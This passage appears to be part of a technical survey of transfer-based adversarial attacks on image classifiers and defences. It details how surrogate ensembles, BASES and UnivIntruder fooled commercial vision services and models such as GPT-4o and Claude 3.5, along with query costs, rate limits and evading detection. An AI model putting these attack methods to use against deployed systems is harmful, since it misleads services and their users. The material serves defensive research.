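The high cross-family success rates come mostly from undefended targets. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17%. A difference in architecture cannot explain this drop, because the rate also fell from 90.11% to 2.92% between two ResNet-50s that differed in their training, under a limit of 4 steps. With a limit of 16 steps, LGV succeeded 99.66% of the time against the undefended ResNet-50 and 15.16% of the time against the defended one.

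Among the best-defended models, it made almost no difference whether the target was a CNN or a transformer. LGV, with a standard CNN as the surrogate, fooled a robust ConvNeXt-L (a CNN) 1.07% of the time and a robust Swin-L (a transformer) 1.03% of the time. Square, a query attack that needs no surrogate, fooled them more often, at 8.56% and 8.65% respectively.

The attacker can respond with robust surrogates. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two attacks. GHOST used a single WideResNet, either standard or adversarially trained. BASES used either ten standard CNNs or two robust models (a WideResNet and the transformer Swin-B).

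| Attack and surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, standard | 49.36 | 0.53 |
| GHOST, robust | 17.95 | 8.16 |
| BASES, standard | 81.08 | 1.26 |
| BASES, robust | 17.94 | 12.55 |

Robust surrogates do better against robust targets but much worse against undefended ones. According to Djilani and colleagues, adversarial training removes the weaknesses that ordinary models share, so an attack on a robust surrogate has to exploit others. A comparison of gradients over 1,000 pictures supports this explanation. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the robust models had very different architectures and sizes. However, part of the gain for BASES may come from the close match between Swin-B and Swin-L, which are two sizes of one design with the same kind of defence.

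LGV was an exception. Starting from a robust WideResNet, it still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 81.34% of the time, but it gained little against robust targets. LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which removed its robustness. A white-box attack fooled all ten resulting networks every time, whereas the networks GHOST made from the same model kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%. An attacker therefore has to check that a robust surrogate is still robust after any extra training.

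The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that adversarial training protects less against some newer attacks under a large limit. If their adversarially trained target gets 38.4% of pictures wrong without an attack, then LGV, with an error rate of 44.6%, fooled it on only about a tenth of the remaining pictures, roughly in line with the 15% that Djilani and colleagues measured at the same limit. DRA raised the error rate to 70.8%, which means it fooled the target on about half of the remaining pictures. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients lead away from typical pictures of the category, and the resulting changes may depend less on flaws that adversarial training removes.

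### Whether family or training is the costlier unknown

How the target was trained affects the attack more than its family does, but knowing the training can help the attacker less than knowing the family. Suppose the target is equally likely to be the undefended ResNet-50 or the robust Swin-L, and the attacker uses BASES. An attacker who always chooses the standard surrogates has an average success rate of 41.2%. One who knows how the target was trained and chooses the surrogates to match has a rate of 46.8%. The gain is only 5.6 points because even the right surrogates seldom fool a robust model. In the comparable example based on the 2021 transfer rates, knowing the family added about 23 points.

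If the probability of a robust target is $p$, the two sets of surrogates do equally well when

$$81.08(1-p)+1.26p=17.94(1-p)+12.55p$$

which gives $p\approx0.85$. Standard surrogates are the better choice unless the attacker is at least 85% sure that the target is robust. Ignorance is most expensive at that point, but it still costs less than 10 points. The two possible mistakes are also unequal. Treating the robust target as undefended costs the attacker 11 points, while treating the undefended one as robust costs 63.

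An attacker who needs only one of many pictures to get through may care more about the ratio of success rates. Against the robust Swin-L, BASES is about ten times as likely to succeed with the right surrogates, so learning that the target is robust could be well worth this attacker's effort.

The newer attacks have reduced the benefit of knowing the family. Against the undefended transformers in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS with a ResNet-50 surrogate failed only 5.2% of the time on average, so a perfect choice of surrogate could raise the average success rate by at most 5.2 percentage points. This result is for untargeted attacks with a limit of 16 steps. With a limit of 4, the same attacks may transfer less well between families, and knowing the family could be more useful.

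## Tests against commercial image-recognition services

In most laboratory tests, the attacker still knows that the target was trained on ImageNet and chooses among the same labels as the surrogate. A commercial service such as Google Cloud Vision publishes neither its architecture nor its training data. It returns a list of labels from a vocabulary that outsiders can discover only by sending pictures. Success rates against public models may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack works on such a service.

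### Counting successes when the labels do not match

When the labels are unknown, it is hard to decide whether an attack worked. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an unaltered picture of a baseball. Amazon's Rekognition labelled it "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A test that used only the top label would count this as a mistake.

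For their own tests, they chose ten ImageNet categories and listed by hand the labels that each service might reasonably return for each category. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% from Google and Amazon, and below 10% from the Chinese services Aliyun and Baidu, which give lower scores. Let $P$ be the service's response, a set of labels $l$ with confidences $s$. The service recognises category $c$ if

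$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\quad s>\sigma\ \text{ and }\ l\in M_c$$

where $\sigma$ is the confidence threshold and $M_c$ the list of acceptable labels. The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures in which the service no longer recognises the true category. The matching rate is the share in which it recognises the wrong category that the surrogate chose. One response can contain both categories, so a picture can count as a match without being misclassified.

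Both rates include answers the service would have given without any attack. Some lists also contain broad labels such as "sports", which make a match easier.

### Success rates on four platforms

Mao and colleagues altered 200 pictures in 180 ways each and sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to all four services. Each way combined a surrogate model with one of nine attack algorithms. All the surrogates were convolutional networks, mostly ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, with or without pretraining. The ResNets were trained on ordinary pictures, randomly transformed ones, or a set that included adversarial examples. They accounted for 162 of the 180 combinations, and Inception-v3 and VGG-16 accounted for the other 18. The perturbation limit was about 25 steps out of 255, enough for faint noise to be visible.

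The table gives the average rates for the ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked a combination at random could expect these results. A better choice of algorithm helps. According to the study's regression, the one-step attack FGSM on a ResNet without pretraining would mislead Google about 31% of the time. In a second test, the services had to tell men from women, a function Google did not offer. Average success rates against the other services ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

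The ranking of the services depends on whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one. Baidu was fairly easy to mislead but the hardest to steer towards a particular wrong answer, while Aliyun was the hardest to mislead and among the easiest to steer.

### How little the choice of surrogate mattered

Among the ResNet results, the choice of target service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in the misclassification rate, and the attack algorithm accounted for another 24.3%. Pretraining and the type of training data together accounted for 1.1%, and the number of layers accounted for almost none.

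Mao and colleagues compared ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as surrogates and found that none was consistently the best. This contradicts a laboratory comparison of 18 models by Su and colleagues, in which adversarial examples made with VGG models transferred widely, while those made with other models rarely worked outside their own series. Mao and colleagues' result is not evidence that the architecture family is unimportant, because all three surrogates are convolutional networks.

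The results on depth also differ from earlier work, in which simpler surrogates did better. On the object pictures, the three ResNet depths did equally well. Among VGG surrogates, VGG-16 did 7.8 percentage points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. But the comparison seems to have included only one network of each depth, so VGG-16's lead may be specific to that checkpoint. The earlier work also defined simplicity by how much a model's loss varies rather than by depth.

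For object pictures, pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. If pretraining simply made the surrogate more similar to the target, both rates should have risen. In the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, pretraining made a ViT a much better surrogate, but the target had been trained on the same large dataset.

One laboratory finding, that simple attacks transfer better than elaborate ones, held up. FGSM did 7 points better than PGD and 12 points better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify the image. The overall size of the change ($\ell_2$) predicted success much better than the largest change to any single colour value ($\ell_\infty$).

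To test this, Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every colour value at random by the maximum allowed amount. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per picture until one fooled the surrogate. This noise, which uses no gradients, fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. On every platform, its success rate was higher than the average for the real attacks. The services may have been sensitive to strong noise, which would explain why the surrogate's design made so little difference.

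### Adjusting the mixture after a few answers

BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, uses a service's answers to change how much each surrogate counts. For a given set of weights $w$, the attacker computes the perturbation $\delta(w)$ that best fools the weighted ensemble, and then looks for the weights that work best on the target $f$:

$$\max_w\ L\big(f(x+\delta(w)),y\big),\qquad \delta(w)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,L_k(x+\delta,y)$$

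All 20 surrogates start with a weight of 0.05. If the first picture fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new pictures, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by the same amount. The attacker sends both to the target, keeps the weights that produced the more effective one, and moves on to the next surrogate. If the target responds most to changes that fool DenseNets, the weights shift towards DenseNets without the attacker having to identify the target's architecture. The method needs confidence scores, which Google's service returned.

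The test on Google used 100 pictures that the service had labelled correctly and a limit of 12 steps. BASES succeeded on 91% of the pictures with an average of 2.9 queries per picture, compared with eight for an earlier method. An attack counted as a success if the top label changed, even if the correct label was now second among the ten or so that Google usually returned. By the criterion that Mao and colleagues used, such a picture could still have counted as recognised.

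The low number of queries also suggests that the attack adapted little. Each adjustment takes two queries after the first, so 2.9 queries allow about one adjustment, which changes one surrogate's weight by a tenth. Most of the success must have come from the variety of the surrogates and from having more than one attempt. Brau and colleagues likewise found that adjusting the weights did not beat a plain average.

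Of the 20 surrogates, 19 were convolutional and one was a ViT-B-16. In a laboratory test, an attacker used VGG-19's answers to prepare a series of targeted perturbations, then tried them in order on six other models. The perturbations eventually fooled the five convolutional models almost every time. Against the sixth, ViT-L-16, the success rate was 18% on the first attempt and 63% after the whole series. If a service runs on a ViT, a mostly convolutional mixture of surrogates could do much worse than it did on Google in 2022.

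The results of both 2022 studies are old, and providers can replace their models without notice. Amazon said at the time that its service kept learning from new data.

### Tests since 2025

Recent attacks using either convolutional or transformer surrogates succeed against live services. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used a ViT-B surrogate. Its best attack succeeded on 86% of 50 pictures at Baidu and 80% at Aliyun, counting only pictures that the services had first classified correctly.

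In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SEA, an attack that randomly picks four of 20 CNNs at each step. This lets it draw on all 20 with about as much computing as four would need. Against two ViTs in the laboratory, SEA had an average success rate of 78%, compared with 53% for four fixed CNNs. The researchers then asked two vision-language models, Qwen and ChatGLM, for a one-word label for each of 100 altered pictures. SEA changed the label 52% of the time for Qwen and 50% for ChatGLM, compared with 40% and 39% for the four fixed CNNs. Any different word counted as a success, even if it was a harmless synonym.

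These rates can't show which family makes the better surrogate, because the attacks, pictures and definitions of success all differ. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) shows how much the choice of pictures matters. Baidu labelled only 48.5% of that study's pictures correctly even without an attack, and one of the stronger attacks cut this to 14.6%. The ranking of attacks also varied between services. On Huawei's service, the simple momentum attack from 2018 was more effective than four later ones.

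The largest difference between surrogates appears in tests of UnivIntruder, an attack that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, built on a single CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. It computes one perturbation that the attacker can add to any picture to make it look like, say, a hen to a classifier. Let $d$ be the change that the perturbation causes in CLIP's image embedding. Let $t$ be the difference between the text embeddings of "hen" and of the picture's own label, and $n_j$ the same difference for each other label $j$. The attack maximises

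$$\log\frac{e^{\cos(d,t)}}{e^{\cos(d,t)}+\sum_j e^{\cos(d,n_j)}}$$

so that the picture moves towards "hen" and away from everything else. At each step it also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the picture, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. The attacker needs a list of labels but not the target's training data. Against the live services, Xu and colleagues used perturbations prepared for ImageNet's labels, although the services do not restrict themselves to that list.

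Each service received 100 altered pictures, submitted by hand, with a limit of 16 steps. The last column of the table gives the highest rate among four rival attacks, which relied on CNNs trained on ImageNet.

| Service | UnivIntruder | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Google image search | 53% | 12% |
| Baidu image search | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao image search | 68% | 16% |
| JD image search | 79% | 21% |
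| Claude 3.5 | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11% |

The definition of success was again generous. For the search services, it included results that only resembled a hen or belonged to a similar category. For the language models, it included answers that named both the hen and the original object. GPT-4o named only the hen for 16% of the pictures, and Claude 3.5 for 52%.

The gap between UnivIntruder and its rivals does not show that a transformer is the better surrogate for a live service, because the attack method and the surrogate's training data also differed. When Xu and colleagues gave three of the rivals the same CLIP surrogate in the laboratory, those rivals' average success rates fell from 41–67% to 9–28%. Removing UnivIntruder's random transformations cut its success rate against ResNets trained on ImageNet from 77.6% to 2.4%.

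CLIP's advantage may come from its training on billions of captioned pictures, which probably resemble a commercial service's data more than ImageNet does. Xu and colleagues do not report running UnivIntruder on a CLIP version with a ResNet image encoder, a test that would help separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture family.

Attacks can transfer poorly even between two transformers. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives preliminary figures for an attack on AI agents that succeeded about 82% of the time against a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, but only 39–52% of the time against three other transformer encoders. Combining surrogates helped more reliably. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13–16% of the time with one vision-language model as the surrogate and 41% with two.

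Tests on newer closed models have not settled the question of architecture family. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes tests on GPT-5.4 and uses models as image classifiers, but both of its surrogates, CLIP and BLIP-2, have transformer image encoders, so it does not compare transformer surrogates with convolutional ones.

### Queries, compression and visible noise

An attacker who relies on a service's answers has to pay for them and risks attracting attention. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured both on a ResNet-152 that they ran themselves as a stand-in for a remote service. The attacker received confidence scores and had to make the network label a cat as a dog.

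The ECLIPSE attack changes one colour value at a time to see how the score responds, and spreads each result to neighbouring pixels by blurring. It uses a surrogate, a DenseNet-201, only to find the parts of the picture that matter most. The surrogate reduced the median number of queries by 18%, from 9,880 to 8,125, although it and the target network were both convolutional.

Rate limits slow such an attack but do not stop it. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's face-recognition service allows 20 requests a minute for free and 10 a second by default for paying customers. At those rates, 8,125 queries would take nearly seven hours on the free service and just under 14 minutes on the paid one. A provider may hinder the attack more by checking for thousands of nearly identical pictures.

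Starting a query attack from a good initial perturbation can save far more queries than ECLIPSE's surrogate did. When Xu and colleagues started a label-only attack on a ResNet-50 from a UnivIntruder perturbation, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. The surrogate was a transformer and the target was a CNN, so a surrogate from the other architecture family can still help a query attacker.

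The alteration also has to keep working after the picture is processed, and it has to go undetected. Panebianco and colleagues tested this by compressing the pictures as JPEGs, training a detector on their frequency patterns, and asking 127 people how altered the pictures looked.

| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 confidence after compression | Lost less than 0.3 | Detector's AUC (guessing: 0.5) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
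|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

SimBA-DCT's pictures looked the most natural, but compression weakened nearly all of them. ECLIPSE had the best overall balance, though the study overstates its resistance to compression by describing the 89.3% as successful attacks. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the network's confidence in "dog" exceeds 0.5, so a picture that loses 0.2 of that confidence in compression may no longer count as a dog. The tests also used different limits, about 25 steps for compression and detection and about 13 for the survey, so they do not show that the same picture can both survive compression and look natural.

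UnivIntruder is also more effective when its noise is more visible. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, it succeeded 96.3% of the time with a limit of 32 steps and 71.1% with a limit of 16. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial attacks judged the noise invisible in 64.5% of pictures at 16 steps, but largely visible at 32.

Some vision-language models can detect the noise. GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer over the real picture in 24% of cases, GPT-4 did so in 10%, and Claude 3.5 did so in none.

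## Defences built around the attacker's likely surrogate models

A defender usually can't tell which surrogate model an attacker will use, but can list the likely ones. Public models are free to download, so most attackers will probably start from one of them. The defender can train the classifier to resist attacks computed on these models, or use the models to test how vulnerable it is. A defender who catches an adversarial example can also try to work out which surrogate the attacker used.

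### A threat model limited to public surrogates

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to defend against an attacker who can use any public model for the same task as a surrogate, together with any known transfer attack. This attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, or send the many queries that a query attack needs.

These limits on the threat model reflect what a defender can achieve by other means. Keeping the weights secret rules out white-box attacks, and monitoring can catch someone who sends thousands of similar pictures. Neither measure stops a transfer attack, which may need only one submission. But the threat model excludes some realistic attackers, such as the one Mahmood and colleagues simulated, who trained a ViT surrogate on labels from the target model.

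### One network against many attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and an attack method. In a simple version, the defender trains a separate network against each of the attacker's options and then picks one of these networks at random. In a test on CIFAR-10 with four surrogates and PGD, the defender classified 73.0% of the altered pictures correctly when both sides chose their probabilities optimally.

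A single network trained against all four attacks did much better, with an accuracy of 90.4% to 96.3% depending on the surrogate. PubDef therefore trains one network $f_\theta$ by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture $x$ after attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered pictures, and the second teaches it to classify the altered ones correctly. No efficient method is known for finding the best weights. On CIFAR-10, picking one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as anything else. On ImageNet, it gave an accuracy of 58.6% under attack, compared with 63.0% when the weights followed the network's current losses.

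Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks against the network itself as it learns, so the network has to resist the worst change within the perturbation limit. PubDef's attacks come from fixed surrogates and cover far fewer possible changes, which probably explains why it loses so little accuracy on unaltered pictures. The defender can also compute the attacks in advance, which roughly halves the training time for a run of 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

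### Choosing surrogates by how they were trained

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the training procedure mattered most in choosing surrogates, though they also considered varying the architecture. They sorted the public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit, and training to withstand corruptions such as blur and noise. PubDef uses one surrogate from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it uses only three because public models with $\ell_2$ training were hard to find.

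They initially chose the most robust model from each robust group and an arbitrary model from the ordinary group as surrogates. They then attacked the trained network using every public model, and replaced a surrogate if another model in its group produced a stronger attack. They made no replacements for CIFAR-10 and one for each of the other two datasets.

Omitting a group reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but by very different amounts.

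| Surrogates used in training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 83.4% |
| No $\ell_\infty$ model | 80.6% |
| No $\ell_2$ model | 60.1% |
| No corruption-trained model | 56.9% |

Using 8, 12 or all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. The choice of model within each group also mattered, and picking one at random from each group gave an average accuracy under attack of 77.3%.

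### Accuracy with and without an attack

The tests combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, giving 264 attacks per dataset. The defended networks were a WideResNet for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, followed by accuracy under the most effective of the 264 attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
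|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef also beat two defences that train ensembles of deliberately different networks. When combined with adversarial training, those two defences reached 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

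The comparison with adversarial training is probably too favourable to PubDef on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacker's lists of surrogates for these datasets appear to include the network that represents adversarial training in the table, so one of the attacks on it would have been a white-box attack. This is a danger for anyone who deploys a public checkpoint, but not for a defender who does their own adversarial training. The zeros for undefended networks may have a similar cause, since transfer attacks rarely fool a network every time. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network is not on the attacker's list, and PubDef still did 19.8 points better.

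The figures are for an attacker who picks the best combination of surrogate and method, so they do not depend on hiding the architecture. However, this attacker uses the same combination for every picture. An attacker who tried several on each picture would succeed more often, and the threat model allows more than one submission.

PubDef's resistance carried over well to attacks it had not trained on. It trained only on PGD attacks that used three or four surrogates. Accuracy fell from 90.3% against those attacks to 88.6% against the strongest of all 264 on CIFAR-10, from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is the cleanest test of new surrogates, because results against all the public models had influenced the choice of training surrogates for the other two datasets.

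Attacks computed on four surrogates together did no better than the best single-surrogate attack and left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But each ensemble had one member from each training group, which is the mixture PubDef is trained to resist, and the tests did not include newer attacks such as OPS and MEF.

### Whether PubDef needs both CNN and transformer surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that PubDef does not need surrogates from both CNNs and transformers, although they did not test it with either family left out. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ and corruption groups, whose omission did the most harm, appear to contain only CNNs. A network trained against a single corruption-trained model stayed more than 80% accurate under attacks from the ordinary group, which includes two transformers, a ViT and a BEiT.

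Measurements of the perturbations also suggest that what matters is how a surrogate was trained, rather than its architecture family. Sitawarin and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations for the same picture, which is 1 when both point the same way. It averaged 0.23 for surrogates with $\ell_\infty$ training and 0.24 for those with $\ell_2$ training, but only 0.04 for ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found a similar pattern in the gradients of robust models.

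Every defended network was a CNN, so this evidence applies only to convolutional targets. Attacks from ViTs may also have been weak against these targets even without the defence, so a defence could resist them without having learned much about transformers. On ImageNet, the strongest attack came from Microsoft's ResNet-50, a public model with the same design as the defended network. Knowing the design may therefore help an attacker choose a surrogate, even against PubDef.

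### White-box and query attacks on PubDef

An attacker with the weights can use PGD to reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef is therefore unsuitable for a model that runs on customers' devices, where someone could extract the weights.

PubDef is also weak against query attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square, a query attack that uses the target's scores, with and without a defence that adds random noise to each incoming picture.

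| Network | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

The noise makes PubDef about as resistant as adversarial training, but reduces its advantage on unaltered pictures from 10.8 points to 3.9. Attackers may also use more than 1,000 queries.

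Returning only the top label does not solve the problem. An attack that used only the labels from 1,000 queries needed an average change of about 12 steps out of 255 to fool PubDef on CIFAR-10, compared with 7 for an undefended network and 39 for the adversarially trained one.

### Estimating risk with similar and dissimilar surrogates

A defender who does not want to retrain the classifier can still measure how well it resists attacks made with likely surrogates. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a procedure for organisations that must demonstrate security under rules such as the EU's AI Act. Testing every possible surrogate is infeasible, so the paper recommends at least three, including one very similar to the target and one very different. Attacks should transfer well from the similar one, while the different one may reveal weaknesses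 that the similar one does not share. A regression model then estimates the overall risk from the results.

The procedure measures similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same pictures. For a layer in the first network, the defender computes a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ shows how similarly the layer responds to pictures $i$ and $j$. The matrix $L$ does the same for a layer in the second network. After centring both matrices so that their rows and columns average zero, the defender computes

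$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if both layers represent the same pictures as similar, and 0 if their patterns of similarity are unrelated. Averaging the results over pairs of layers gives a score for the two networks. Computing this score requires access to the target's internals, which a defender has but an outside attacker does not.

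Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar if its similarity score is at least about 0.55 and dissimilar if it is at most about 0.35. They ran no experiments of their own. The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 CNNs and no transformers. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If they are roughly normally distributed, only about 2% of pairs pass each threshold, so a defender choosing among the other 19 networks would often find no similar surrogate or no dissimilar one.

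The evidence that similarity predicts transfer is also weak. Klause and Bunzel tried several measures of correlation and found no consistent relationship. SqueezeNet and MNASNet, both small CNNs, were the two most similar networks, but attacks transferred between them at one of the lowest rates.

They then trained a decision tree to predict an attack's success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the measured rate. Only about 3% were that close for white-box methods such as PGD, which transfer attackers normally run on their surrogates. For these methods, always predicting the average would have produced smaller errors than the tree did.

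Even the good result may have little to do with similarity, because the same networks appeared in the training and test data. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, so the tree could have learned how vulnerable each one usually is. Several attacks also succeeded more often after transfer (about 93%) than the average attack did on the network it was made for (87%), and PGD succeeded more often when it had to produce a particular wrong label. Other studies find the opposite in both cases, which suggests a problem with how the experiment counted successes.

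### Robust models as test surrogates

How a surrogate was trained may be a better guide than its CKA score. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 CNNs and ViTs. They tested attacks from four small designs, including a ViT, on eight larger ones, using momentum integrated gradients with a limit of 16 steps. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

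| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates were generally more effective both within and between the two architecture families. A defender who tested a robust classifier only with ordinary surrogates would therefore greatly overestimate its security.

Other studies disagree about undefended targets. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks across 181 models. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 25 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones by an average of 1.7 points. Djilani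 and colleagues also found robust surrogates much worse against an undefended target. The disagreement may come from Awad and colleagues' larger attack limit and their mild adversarial training, which used a limit of only 2 steps. Until this is settled, a defender should test with both kinds of surrogate.

### Reading the surrogate from an adversarial example

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* that an adversarial example can reveal the model it was made on. An attack that follows a surrogate's gradient leaves traces of that gradient in the picture, which remain when the attacker sends the picture to another target. A defender who collected such pictures could learn which surrogates attackers use, then train or test against those.

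Yao and colleagues trained 135 networks from five designs: ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13. Within each design, they varied the filter size, the activation function and the share of weights removed by pruning, with three options for each. They attacked all the networks and trained a small CNN to predict a network's design and these three other attributes from the perturbation $\delta$.

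A defender normally has only the altered picture $x+\delta$, not the original. A second network $g$ therefore estimates the perturbation, and the two networks train together to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\beta\,\big|g(x+\delta)-\delta\big|+\sum_{a=1}^{4}L\big(m^a(g(x+\delta)),\,y^a\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average error in the estimated perturbation. In the second, $m^a$ is the prediction for attribute $a$ and $y^a$ is its true value. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

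The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Guessing would identify the design 20% of the time and all four attributes 0.7% of the time. The limit for FGSM and PGD was 8 steps.

| Attack | Design, exact perturbation | All four, exact perturbation | Design, altered picture only | All four, altered picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.9% | 82.0% | 95.7% | 72.7% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 73.1% | 84.6% | 46.1% |
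| Carlini-Wagner | 97.3% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

Small perturbations are hard to recover without the original image, which probably explains the low figures for Carlini-Wagner. Square leaves few traces because it searches at random instead of following a gradient. In a test limited to ResNet9 networks, accuracy on the other three attributes averaged 44% for Square even with the exact perturbation, compared with 33% for guessing.

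The training and test images differed, but the 135 attacked networks were the same, so the method may recognise individual checkpoints rather than their designs. That would still be useful against attackers who download well-known models. The method performed much worse on unfamiliar attack methods, and its predictions of the other attributes quickly became less accurate when the surrogate's design was missing from the training data. It was also less accurate on surrogates with adversarial training, which attackers have good reason to use against a robust target.

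Yao and colleagues found that the method most often confused pairs of surrogates whose attacks transferred easily to each other, such as copies that differed only in pruning. These mistakes should matter little to a defender, since a classifier that resists attacks made with one surrogate in such a pair will probably resist attacks made with the other.

Another suggested defence is to respond to an attack with a classifier that differs from the surrogate. In tests with ResNet9 networks, accuracy under attack was 0% when the target matched the surrogate in every attribute. It rose to 10.9% with different pruning, 31.2% with a different filter size, 50.1% with a different activation function and 66.3% with all three changed. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 91%. A provider would need several classifiers and would have to identify the surrogate before answering. An attacker could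 defeat this defence by using several surrogates, because no single model would then account for the perturbation.

All 135 networks were CNNs, so the experiments do not show whether a defender could tell that an attacker's surrogate was a ViT.

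## Keeping the architecture secret: how it leaks and what secrecy is worth

PubDef works only while its weights stay secret, but it was tested against attackers who may have a model with the same architecture. Many operators keep the architecture secret too. How much security this adds depends on how easily outsiders can discover the architecture and how much knowing it helps them.

### Documents and responses that name the model

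MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *Discover AI Model Family* describes two ways to find out what general kind of model a system uses. The attacker can read the documentation, or send carefully constructed examples and categorise the model by its responses. According to the entry, this knowledge helps the attacker find a way to attack the model and tailor the attack to it.

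Reading the documentation takes no queries, and companies often publish more than they need to. Lu (2023) advertised in *Announcing general availability of Azure AI Vision Image Analysis 4.0 API* that the new version of Microsoft's commercial image-analysis service used the company's Florence model. Anyone who knows the name can look for research papers about it. A copy of the ATLAS data kept by CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg, lists searching for such papers as a separate technique. According to its entry, organisations often train an open-source architecture on private data, so an attacker who learns the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate.

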